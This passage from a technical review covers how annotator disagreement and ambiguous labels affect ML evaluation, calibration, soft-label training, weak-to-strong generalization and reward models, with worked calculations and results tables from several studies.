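If "yes" means that the weak label is wrong, the example gives 80/1,000 and (80 + 200)/1,000.

In a large dataset, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between language models as a stand-in for *A*ᵢ, written *Â*ᵢ, and correct its mistakes with a random sample that people review. With *S*ᵢ = 1 for reviewed items and π for the share reviewed, the corrected value is

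*Ã*ᵢ = *Â*ᵢ + (*S*ᵢ/π)(*A*ᵢ − *Â*ᵢ)

Suppose that the models flag 1,500 of 10,000 texts and that 3,000 of the other 8,500 have the label "yes". The uncorrected bounds are 30% and 45%. Reviewers then check a random 500 texts, so π = 0.05 and each reviewed text stands for 20. They find 55 ambiguous texts that the models missed and 30 clear ones that the models flagged. The corrected number of ambiguous texts is

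1,500 + 20 × (55 − 30) = 2,000

Correcting the lower bound also means removing the missed texts from its count of "yes" labels and adding back the wrongly flagged ones. If 27 of the 55 missed texts and 12 of the 30 wrongly flagged texts are labelled "yes", the count becomes 3,000 − 20 × (27 − 12) = 2,700. The corrected bounds are 27% and 47%. A missed text gets an *Ã*ᵢ of 20 and a wrongly flagged one gets −19, so the values are meaningful only when added up.

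The correction removes bias on average but leaves sampling error, which gives the estimate of 2,000 a margin of about ±360. Scaling up from the 500 reviewed texts alone would give the same estimate with a margin of ±350, so models this weak at detecting ambiguity don't make the estimate more precise. If the models had missed only 20 of the sample's 100 ambiguous texts and wrongly flagged 20 clear ones, the margin would fall to about ±250.

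The basic formula also assumes that the observed labels are right on every clear text, which is false for most weak models. In an extended version, reviewers also write the correct label for each clear text in the sample, and the calculation uses those labels to correct for the weak model's errors in the same way.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the extended version to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 of about 4,500 speech segments and judged 24 ambiguous. The original analysis used regression, in which each segment's label raises or lowers the estimated effect by a known amount. They could therefore compute each bound by giving every ambiguous segment the label that moved the estimate furthest in one direction. Defensible labels for these segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Two standard methods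 gave much narrower ranges, but only because they assume that every segment has one right label.

These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. The extreme values might require reading the same kind of phrase one way in one country's speeches and the opposite way in another's, which no consistent labelling rule would do. A team with wide bounds could recalculate the result under each plausible rule, which would probably give a narrower range.

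### Weighting errors by human consensus

Instead of deciding which labels are acceptable, a team can count errors on close votes less heavily. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose this for yes-or-no labels. Each item's cost depends on its votes:

cost = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

*Normalized excess cost* is the total cost of the items a model gets wrong divided by the total cost of all items. An item with a 10–0 vote has a cost of ln 11 = 2.40, and one with a 6–4 vote has a cost of ln(7/5) = 0.34, so an error on the unanimous item counts about seven times as much.

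On a large set of online comments, one toxicity classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on close votes. For photos of turkeys with possible injuries, the corresponding figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. The score was somewhat sensitive to the cost formula. For the comments, it was 1.6% when costs were based on the vote margin and 0.9% when they were based on entropy. Using the score instead of the ordinary error rate rarely changed which model did best, since the rank correlation between the two was about 0.95 to 0.98.

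The method needs care with three labels. Suppose that the 800 clear items in the running example had 10–0 votes and the 200 ambiguous ones 6–4 votes, and the team applies the formula to the top two labels. The weak model's score against majority labels is then

(80 × 2.40 + 90 × 0.34) / (800 × 2.40 + 200 × 0.34) = 11.2%

This is almost the same as the 11% from acceptable sets, but the two methods treat the 90 departures from the majority differently. The formula discounts all of them, so the 30 indefensible labels together count about as much as four errors on clear items. Acceptable sets count those 30 in full and ignore the other 60.

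Consensus can also be a poor guide to importance. Kang and Mussmann warn that a team could use low costs to excuse errors on items that affect groups with few members among the annotators. They recommend checking whether low agreement is associated with particular groups. Costs based on a language model's confidence are a weak substitute for vote-based costs, since the correlation between the two was only 0.09 for the comments and 0.25 for the turkeys.

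### Confidence when the truth is ambiguous

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that a model's measured calibration depends on which label counts as correct. Suppose a model is 95% confident in the majority label on items where annotators split 60/40. It is always right when scored against majority labels, so it looks 5 points underconfident. If it is scored against a randomly chosen annotator's label instead, it is right 60% of the time and 35 points overconfident.

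A common fix for poor calibration, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Tao and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the labels in one of three clusters were split 70/30. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62. Calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while error against labels from random annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

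On ChaosNLI, fitting to majority labels helped because the models started out extremely overconfident, but fitting to the annotators' labels helped much more. The table shows calibration error against random annotators for two models.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Majority labels | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| All 100 annotators' labels | 3.22% | 3.45% |
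| One random annotator's label per item | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Majority labels, softened by the model's average doubt | 4.16% | 2.65% |

One label per item is enough here because the team estimates a single number from about 1,500 items, so chance differences between annotators average out. A single label is still weak evidence about any particular item. A team that has kept only majority labels can shift some probability from each one to the other labels, with the amount based on the model's average uncertainty. This worked nearly as well for one model and better for the other.

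A model can have low calibration error and still predict inaccurate distributions, because the measure covers only the top label. For this reason, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* considers calibration error unsuitable for contested items. In Tao and colleagues' results, for example, one method that adjusted only the top label's confidence cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 2.65%, but its Brier score was 0.549, worse than the 0.537 from temperature scaling with majority labels.

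A random annotator is also the wrong standard for some purposes. If 8% of labels on clear items are mistakes, as on ChaosNLI's check items, calibrating to annotators lowers the model's confidence to 92% on items with one obvious answer. A team whose labels follow a rule could instead calibrate to the chance that the model's label is in the acceptable set, which is 89% overall in the running example.

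### Predicting distributions and individual annotators

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task, the most direct test of whether models can predict disagreement. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. Systems predicted the label distribution for each item in one task and the label each annotator had chosen in the other.

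Two datasets used rating scales, on which some mistakes are worse than others. If everyone rates a reply 4 for sarcasm, predicting 5 is better than predicting 1, but the absolute differences between the predicted and annotated distributions sum to 2 either way. The organisers therefore used *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 1 for the first prediction and 3 for the second.

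The table compares the best system with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, but the scales differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Distributions: best | Distributions: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (1 to 6 scale) | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony (yes or no, nine languages) | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
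| Paraphrase (−5 to 5 scale) | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VARIERR NLI | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Predicting individual annotators' labels was hardest on the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline.

Part of the measured error on the irony distributions, which also look hard to predict, comes from the gold labels. Items had about five annotators on average, and the score adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and gold distributions. If 70% of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicts exactly 70/30 will still average about 0.35 against five random votes. The best score of 0.422 may therefore be closer to the limit than it seems, and the organisers could test this by collecting more labels on some items.

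The much larger gains on the paraphrase and VARIERR data may not carry over to new projects. The same four people labelled all 500 items in each, and they wrote explanations that the leading systems used as input. An explanation often reveals the label, so scores could be lower on items without one. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well systems predict labels from new annotators.

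The three highest-ranked systems predicted individual annotators' labels first, then combined those predictions into a distribution. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. This greatly improved its results, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model benefited from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. A team that wants to predict disagreement among its own annotators would probably gain more from recording who gave each label than from collecting personal details.

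## Training a strong model on contested items

Suppose 60% of annotators chose entailment for an item and 40% chose neutral. To train a strong model on it, a team can use the majority label, a soft label of 0.6 entailment and 0.4 neutral, or each annotator's label separately. The team can also give the item less weight or drop it. The choice affects how the model answers similar items and how confident it is.

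### What each target teaches the model

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*. If *p* is the target share for each label and *q* is the probability that the model gives it, the loss on an item is

L = −Σ *p* log₂ *q*

For the 60/40 item, with *q* now standing for the probability of entailment, this becomes

L = −0.6 log₂ *q* − 0.4 log₂(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest where 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.6. With the hard label "entailment", the loss is −log₂ *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1.

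| Predicted probability of entailment | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | 1.420 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 2.666 | 0.014 |

When votes split 60/40, the lowest possible average soft-label loss is 0.971 bits, the entropy of that split.

Training on each annotator's label separately has the same optimum as training on soft labels. With six votes for entailment and four for neutral, the total loss is ten times the soft-label loss, so the best prediction for entailment is still 0.6. But each item then counts in proportion to its number of votes. After the two-stage labelling described earlier, an item with 100 votes would count 20 times as much as one with five, unless the team divides each item's loss by its number of votes.

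Lowering a contested item's weight shrinks its loss but does not change which prediction minimises that loss. A majority label with a weight of 0.2 still trains the model towards certainty, with a gradient one fifth as large. Dropping the item removes that gradient, but the strong model will encounter similar items in use, and it may be as confident on them as it learned to be on clear ones.

If a team knows that entailment and neutral are both acceptable but not how many people favour each, it can use the loss −log₂(*q*ₑ + *q*ₙ), where *q*ₑ and *q*ₙ are the model's probabilities for the two labels. This loss is zero whenever the model gives contradiction no probability. The team doesn't have to assume a 50/50 split that nobody measured, but the model can choose the same label every time without penalty.

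### Soft labels against majority labels

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares soft labels with majority labels on ChaosNLI, on 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each, and on 1,103 photos chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement, with about 50 labels each. For each dataset, a large pretrained model converted the inputs into fixed lists of numbers, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on those lists. They tuned the soft-label and majority-label classifiers in the same way and repeated the training ten times.

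| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photos | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distributions on all three datasets, but accuracy clearly rose only on ChaosNLI. The abstract gives 32% as the average reduction in KL divergence, which is actually the figure for the photo dataset. The reductions in the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%.

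Training on soft labels minimises KL divergence, so some improvement in it is unsurprising. A better test is whether the model becomes less certain on the items people disagree about. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photos and from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, though 0.28 is still weak.

Soft labels might help only by making the model less confident, which a team can also do using only the majority label. *Label smoothing* takes a fraction α of the majority label's probability and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels and α = 0.3, every item gets a target of 0.8 for the majority label and 0.1 for each of the others. Kohli compared five smoothing levels with soft labels on ChaosNLI, using a language model that had already learned NLI from other data. Kohli trained the model on 2,179 of the items and tested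 it on 467 others.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft, 100 votes | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing closed more than half of the gap in KL divergence but never improved the entropy correlation by more than 0.002, because it adds the same uncertainty to clear and ambiguous items. Smoothing with α = 0.5 matched people slightly better than soft labels did on the third of items with the most disagreement (0.143 against 0.167), but it was more than twice as far off as soft labels on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

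Soft labels raised accuracy by 0.9 points in this experiment, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* was larger, but its classifier had no earlier training on NLI and still got almost half of the items wrong, so it had more to learn from any extra information. A team should therefore expect soft labels to improve a model's probabilities, but should not count on them to raise accuracy.

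Correcting wrong labels can matter more than softening them. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the two effects by training on the original labels, new majority labels, and then soft labels. On the more ambiguous of two image datasets, new majority labels raised accuracy by 9.0 to 14.8 points on the images people agreed about, most of which were originally mislabelled. Soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1 points across all groups of images.

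*Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that where annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is the correct target and not an estimate of something else. The argument depends largely on the disagreement being legitimate. The 93/7 vote on the headphones pair contains about as much dissent as slips alone would produce, so a soft label would train the strong model to be underconfident about a clear answer. If the labels are meant to apply a rule, a team should remove the labels the rule excludes, then rescale the remaining shares to add up to 1.

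Soft labels don't require 100 votes per item. When Kohli trained on smaller samples of the votes, ten per item gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence. The entropy correlation leveled off at 20 to 50 votes. At Nie and colleagues' rate of about 5 cents a label, ten votes on each of the 2,179 training items would cost about $1,090.

### Using individual votes as hard labels

Hard labels push a model towards certainty only if each item's label is always the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on hard labels that changed from one *epoch*, or pass through the data, to the next. In one version, they drew a random label for each image in every epoch, in proportion to its votes. In another, called multipass, they used each image's actual votes in turn.

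On average, random votes pull the model in the same direction as a soft label. If the model predicts 0.6 for the 60/40 item, a soft label doesn't change its prediction. A vote for entailment pushes the entailment score up with a force of 0.4, and a vote for neutral pushes it down with a force of 0.6. Since 60% of votes are for entailment and 40% are for neutral, the pushes cancel on average: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

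The researchers used 10,000 photos with about 50 votes each, trained on 80% of them, and averaged the results over ten runs. The second column shows cross-entropy against the human votes, where lower is better.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Smoothed majority | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Soft | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
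| One random vote per epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Random votes and soft labels gave practically the same results, and majority labels did clearly worse. The random votes have to keep changing, though. When the researchers kept each one for 50 epochs, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669. When they gave each photo the votes of a different photo, accuracy fell to 12%, about the same as guessing.

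With fewer votes, hard labels that changed during training did somewhat better than soft labels. At five votes per photo, cross-entropy was 0.586 with soft labels, 0.560 with random votes and 0.565 with multipass. A model can fit a fixed 3–2 target exactly, including its sampling error, and changing the labels may make this harder. But each setting had only five runs, and no comparison remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. The advantage was about as large with 50 votes per photo, yet the full data, with roughly that many votes, showed no difference. Redrawing the 50 votes adds some noise, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The tie with full data is therefore better established than the advantage with few votes.

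These results help resolve an apparent conflict over hard labels. The studies that found soft labels better compared them with majority votes, which discard minority votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's hard labels keep minority votes by spreading them over the course of training. Kang and Mussmann cite a large 2025 study with consistent results, in which soft labels and separate training on each annotator's label both beat more complex methods. A team whose software accepts only hard labels can keep all the votes and sample labels from them.

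### Giving ambiguous items more weight

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, give contested items extra weight, on the grounds that disagreement carries information. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write out a probability for each label. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to an item and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. For each answer, the reward is

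reward = *H* × (1 − *D*)

*D* is the *Jensen–Shannon distance* between the model's probabilities and the annotators' distribution. It compares both distributions with their average and ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. *H* is the entropy of the annotators' distribution, rescaled to range from 0 to 1, so the model can earn a larger reward on an evenly split item than on a clear one.

| Training | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI accuracy | Emotion labels: distance | Emotion labels: accuracy |
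|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
| Distribution reward, no weighting | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
| Distribution reward, weighted by entropy | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

On ChaosNLI, rewarding the model for the majority label made it more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the distribution of people's labels than they had been before training. The main result is a 62% reduction in this distance compared with the majority-label model. The unweighted reward reduces it by 60%, so nearly all the benefit comes from training on the distribution.

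Weighting raised ChaosNLI accuracy by another 3.2 points but made both measures slightly worse on GoEmotions, the dataset of emotion labels. It may also not work as intended, because the training method rescales the rewards for each item's answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the item's entropy weight halves the original rewards to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, the rescaled values are the same. The weight therefore cancels out almost completely in the formulas as Wu and colleagues write them.

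The exception is an item on which everyone agrees. Its entropy is zero, so every answer receives zero reward and the model learns nothing from the item. The weighting may therefore work mainly by removing unanimous items, and some of the accuracy difference could be chance variation between training runs.

In principle, whether a contested item deserves more weight depends on its target. When the vote is close, the majority label has a fair chance of being the less popular answer among annotators overall. Even when it isn't, it trains the model to be too certain, so giving the item less weight makes sense. A reliable soft label avoids both problems. With equal weights and enough votes, it already gives the model the right optimum, and these experiments provide little reason to give contested items extra weight.

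### Can a weak model's probabilities replace human votes?

A weak model already produces a probability for every label, and a team could use these probabilities as soft labels. However, when Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities of nine models with ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item in 2020, again using Jensen–Shannon distance, they matched poorly.

| Source of the distribution | SNLI items | MNLI items | αNLI items |
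|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| Best of nine models | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.213 |
| Another 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.042 |

On the MNLI items, no model's predictions were closer to people's labels than equal probabilities, which contain no information about the item. More accurate models weren't closer either. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy on these items, 64%, but a distance of 0.311, while BERT-base had the smallest distance and an accuracy of 56%. All nine models had trained on the single gold labels in SNLI and MNLI, which push predictions towards certainty, as the loss table shows.

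Newer models do better when researchers combine many answers. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave language models the same instructions as human NLI annotators and treated each answer as a separate participant's. They varied the sampling settings, model size within a family, and the mix of model families. Some combinations produced distributions similar to people's, but the models also disagreed in ways that people didn't. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can't simply replace annotators where the diversity of human judgment matters.

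Emotion labels show a larger gap. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, four general-purpose models each labelled 2,000 online comments 40 times per comment, using 28 possible labels. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a much smaller model trained on the same kind of data. This divergence is the square of the distance in the tables above, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap arises because three to five annotators per comment give only a rough estimate of the human distribution over 28 labels.

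But the general-purpose models also did badly on comments where people fully agreed. Their divergence there was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the smaller model. Three of the four chose "disapproval" far too often. The models matched people best on emotions with obvious wording, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. Corrections fitted to human labels reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models and by about 1% for the fourth.

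A probability of 0.6 from annotators means that 60% of them chose the label, while the same probability from a well-calibrated weak model means that the label is right on 60% of similar items. The weak model may be unsure only because it can't solve those items. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it might split its probability between 5 and 10 cents. A strong model that learned to copy this would become unsure about a question it could answer.

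*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the weak model's probabilities improve regression analyses that also use human labels. For training targets, a better option is to collect about ten human votes on each of a few thousand items, train a model to predict the distribution of votes, and test it on held-out items. The results with soft labels and with the smaller emotion model both suggest that training on human votes matters more than the model's general ability.

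### Why the pattern of weak errors matters

Two sets of weak labels with the same error rate can produce very different strong models. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, similar items still have the right label 80% of the time, so the best prediction gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. If the wrong labels are instead exactly those on one recognisable kind of item, the strong model learns the wrong answer for that kind.

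Burns and colleagues tested this by starting with gold labels and flipping as many as their weak model got wrong. Five sets of flipped labels had errors in different places:

- on random items
- on the longest texts
- on the shortest texts
- on the items where a strong model trained on gold labels was least confident
- on the items where that model was most confidently correct

The sixth set contained the weak model's own labels. Although all six sets were equally accurate, the strong models trained on them varied widely. They quickly picked up errors on the longest texts. Models trained on the weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its mistakes, while those trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

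In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to every prompt, so that copying it required no skill. On the original tasks, a student given ordinary training closed about 20% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on gold labels. When the prompt contained the weak answer, the student closed only 0.2% of the gap.

The items on which a well-trained strong model is least confident probably include many ambiguous ones, and label errors on these items may do less harm than one would expect from the error rate. All the tasks were yes-or-no questions. If a calibrated strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on a set of items, about 55% of them have the gold label "yes". Flipping every label changes that to about 45%, so a student that learns the new rate shifts its prediction by only 10 points. On items where the probability was 0.99, flipping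 every label would shift the prediction by 98 points. Many of the flipped labels on ambiguous items may also be defensible, even though they are counted as errors.

A weak model that labels every ambiguous item the same way is a bigger problem, because the student learns to predict that side with certainty, even though all the labels may be acceptable. If the weak model's labels vary from item to item in the same proportions as people's, the training data resembles the sampled votes in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment. The check for one-sided labelling described earlier is therefore worth running both before training and when scoring.

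Methods that help a student resist weak errors can also remove its uncertainty. Burns and colleagues' most successful method for language tasks, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, mixes the weak label with the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student prediction

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. If the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student leans towards "yes", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.90. If the student leans towards "no", the target becomes 0.15. With a GPT-2-level weak model and GPT-4 as the student, this loss raised the share of the gap closed from about half to nearly 80%. That result is based on accuracy on tasks with one gold answer, so it doesn't show what happened on ambiguous items. The formula suggests the student would become overconfident on them.

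### What filtering does to ambiguous items

Another common approach is to train only on weak labels that seem reliable. Burns and colleagues tried keeping just the 5% to 20% of items in each class that the weak model was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filtered the training questions and later recovered some of those they had discarded. A weak model answered each maths question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions on which its most common answer came up often enough. They trained a strong model on these, then had it answer each discarded question ten times. They added its consistent answers to the first set and retrained the original strong model on the combined data. With Llama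 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the harder of two maths tests rose from 18.2% without filtering to 34.0% after the first stage and 35.2% after the second.

As the first filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the strong model worse even though the labels were more accurate. The filter in the Trust Functions study also favoured easier chess puzzles.

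Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong model's own labels for questions it seemed likely to answer correctly. They trained it on other questions with gold answers to predict the probability that its answer was right. When this probability exceeded 0.8, the strong model trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter weak model and a 14-billion-parameter strong one, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on each of three question-answering datasets, for example from 88.1% to 90.6% on science questions.

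Neither study examined ambiguous items, but a calculation shows how a filter like Shi and colleagues' could affect them. Suppose a team keeps an item if at least eight of the weak model's ten answers agree. Suppose also that the model gives its usual answer 92% of the time on clear items, and that its answers on ambiguous items split 60/40, as people's do.

| | Before filtering | Chance of passing | After filtering |
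|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 8,000 | 96% | 7,680 |
| Ambiguous items | 2,000 | 18% | 360 |
| Share ambiguous | 20% | | 4.5% |

The filter removes four-fifths of the ambiguous items. The rest pass because eight or more answers happened to agree, and they enter the training set with one hard label. The strong model is then trained on few ambiguous items, with nothing to mark them as ambiguous.

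If the weak model instead gives the same answer all ten times for each ambiguous item, all 2,000 of these items pass the filter with one-sided labels. Language models' uncertainty follows human disagreement only loosely, so a real filter would probably remove some ambiguous items and keep others with one-sided labels.

Lang and colleagues' method sorts ambiguous items differently. If each gold label came from five votes, even a model that always gave the more popular answer would match the gold label on only 68% of 60/40 items. A well-calibrated prediction would therefore stay below 0.8, so the strong model would learn these items from the weak labels. If the prediction were too high, the strong model would train on its own answer and become more certain of it. The second stage of Shi and colleagues' method carries the same risk, because it also keeps answers the strong model gives consistently.

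A team can test for both problems with its gold set. It should run the filter on the gold items and compare the share of ambiguous items before and after. It should then train one strong model with the filter and one without, and compare their average confidence on items where people split 60/40. If filtering raises that average from 0.70 to 0.95, it has made the model overconfident on those items, even if overall accuracy improved. The team can then return the ambiguous items to the training set with soft labels from people, and apply the filter only to the rest.

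### Reward models and disputed preferences

Chatbot developers face the same choice of target when they train on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to score each response. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of such comparisons, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). After excluding cases with only slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then examined samples of the disputed pairs for causes, allowing more than one per pair. The most common cause was a difference in how much detail people wanted, which contributed to 38% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample.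 Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

The usual way to train a reward model treats the minority's preferences as noise around one true ranking. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs with high agreement. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to satisfy one group of users as decisively as if everyone agreed.

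Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not fix this, which seems to conflict with the results for soft labels. It lowered the MultiPref model's average probability for the preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on high-agreement pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Like label smoothing, it made the model less confident overall rather than specifically on the disputed pairs.

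A single score per response can't distinguish a tie from a dispute. Two responses should get equal scores both when all annotators find them equally good and when half strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

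Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts a tie 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts a tie 20% of the time and a significant preference in each direction 23% of the time.

The researchers tested whether each model could identify disputed pairs, on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. The detection score below is the chance that a model ranks a disputed pair as more disputed than an undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

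| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Adding a variance improved detection without reducing accuracy. Predicting the full distribution of ratings improved detection further on HelpSteer2, where annotators had rated each response separately, though accuracy was slightly lower.

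Zhang and colleagues suggest using these models to find disputed pairs so that developers can remove them or handle them separately. A detection score of 0.65 is too low for automatic removal, since the model ranks about a third of such comparisons wrongly, but the score could still help a team decide which pairs to send to more annotators. Removing the pairs would also leave the chatbot with no guidance on the requests that divide its users. A policy for those cases, such as asking what level of detail the user wants, would be more useful.
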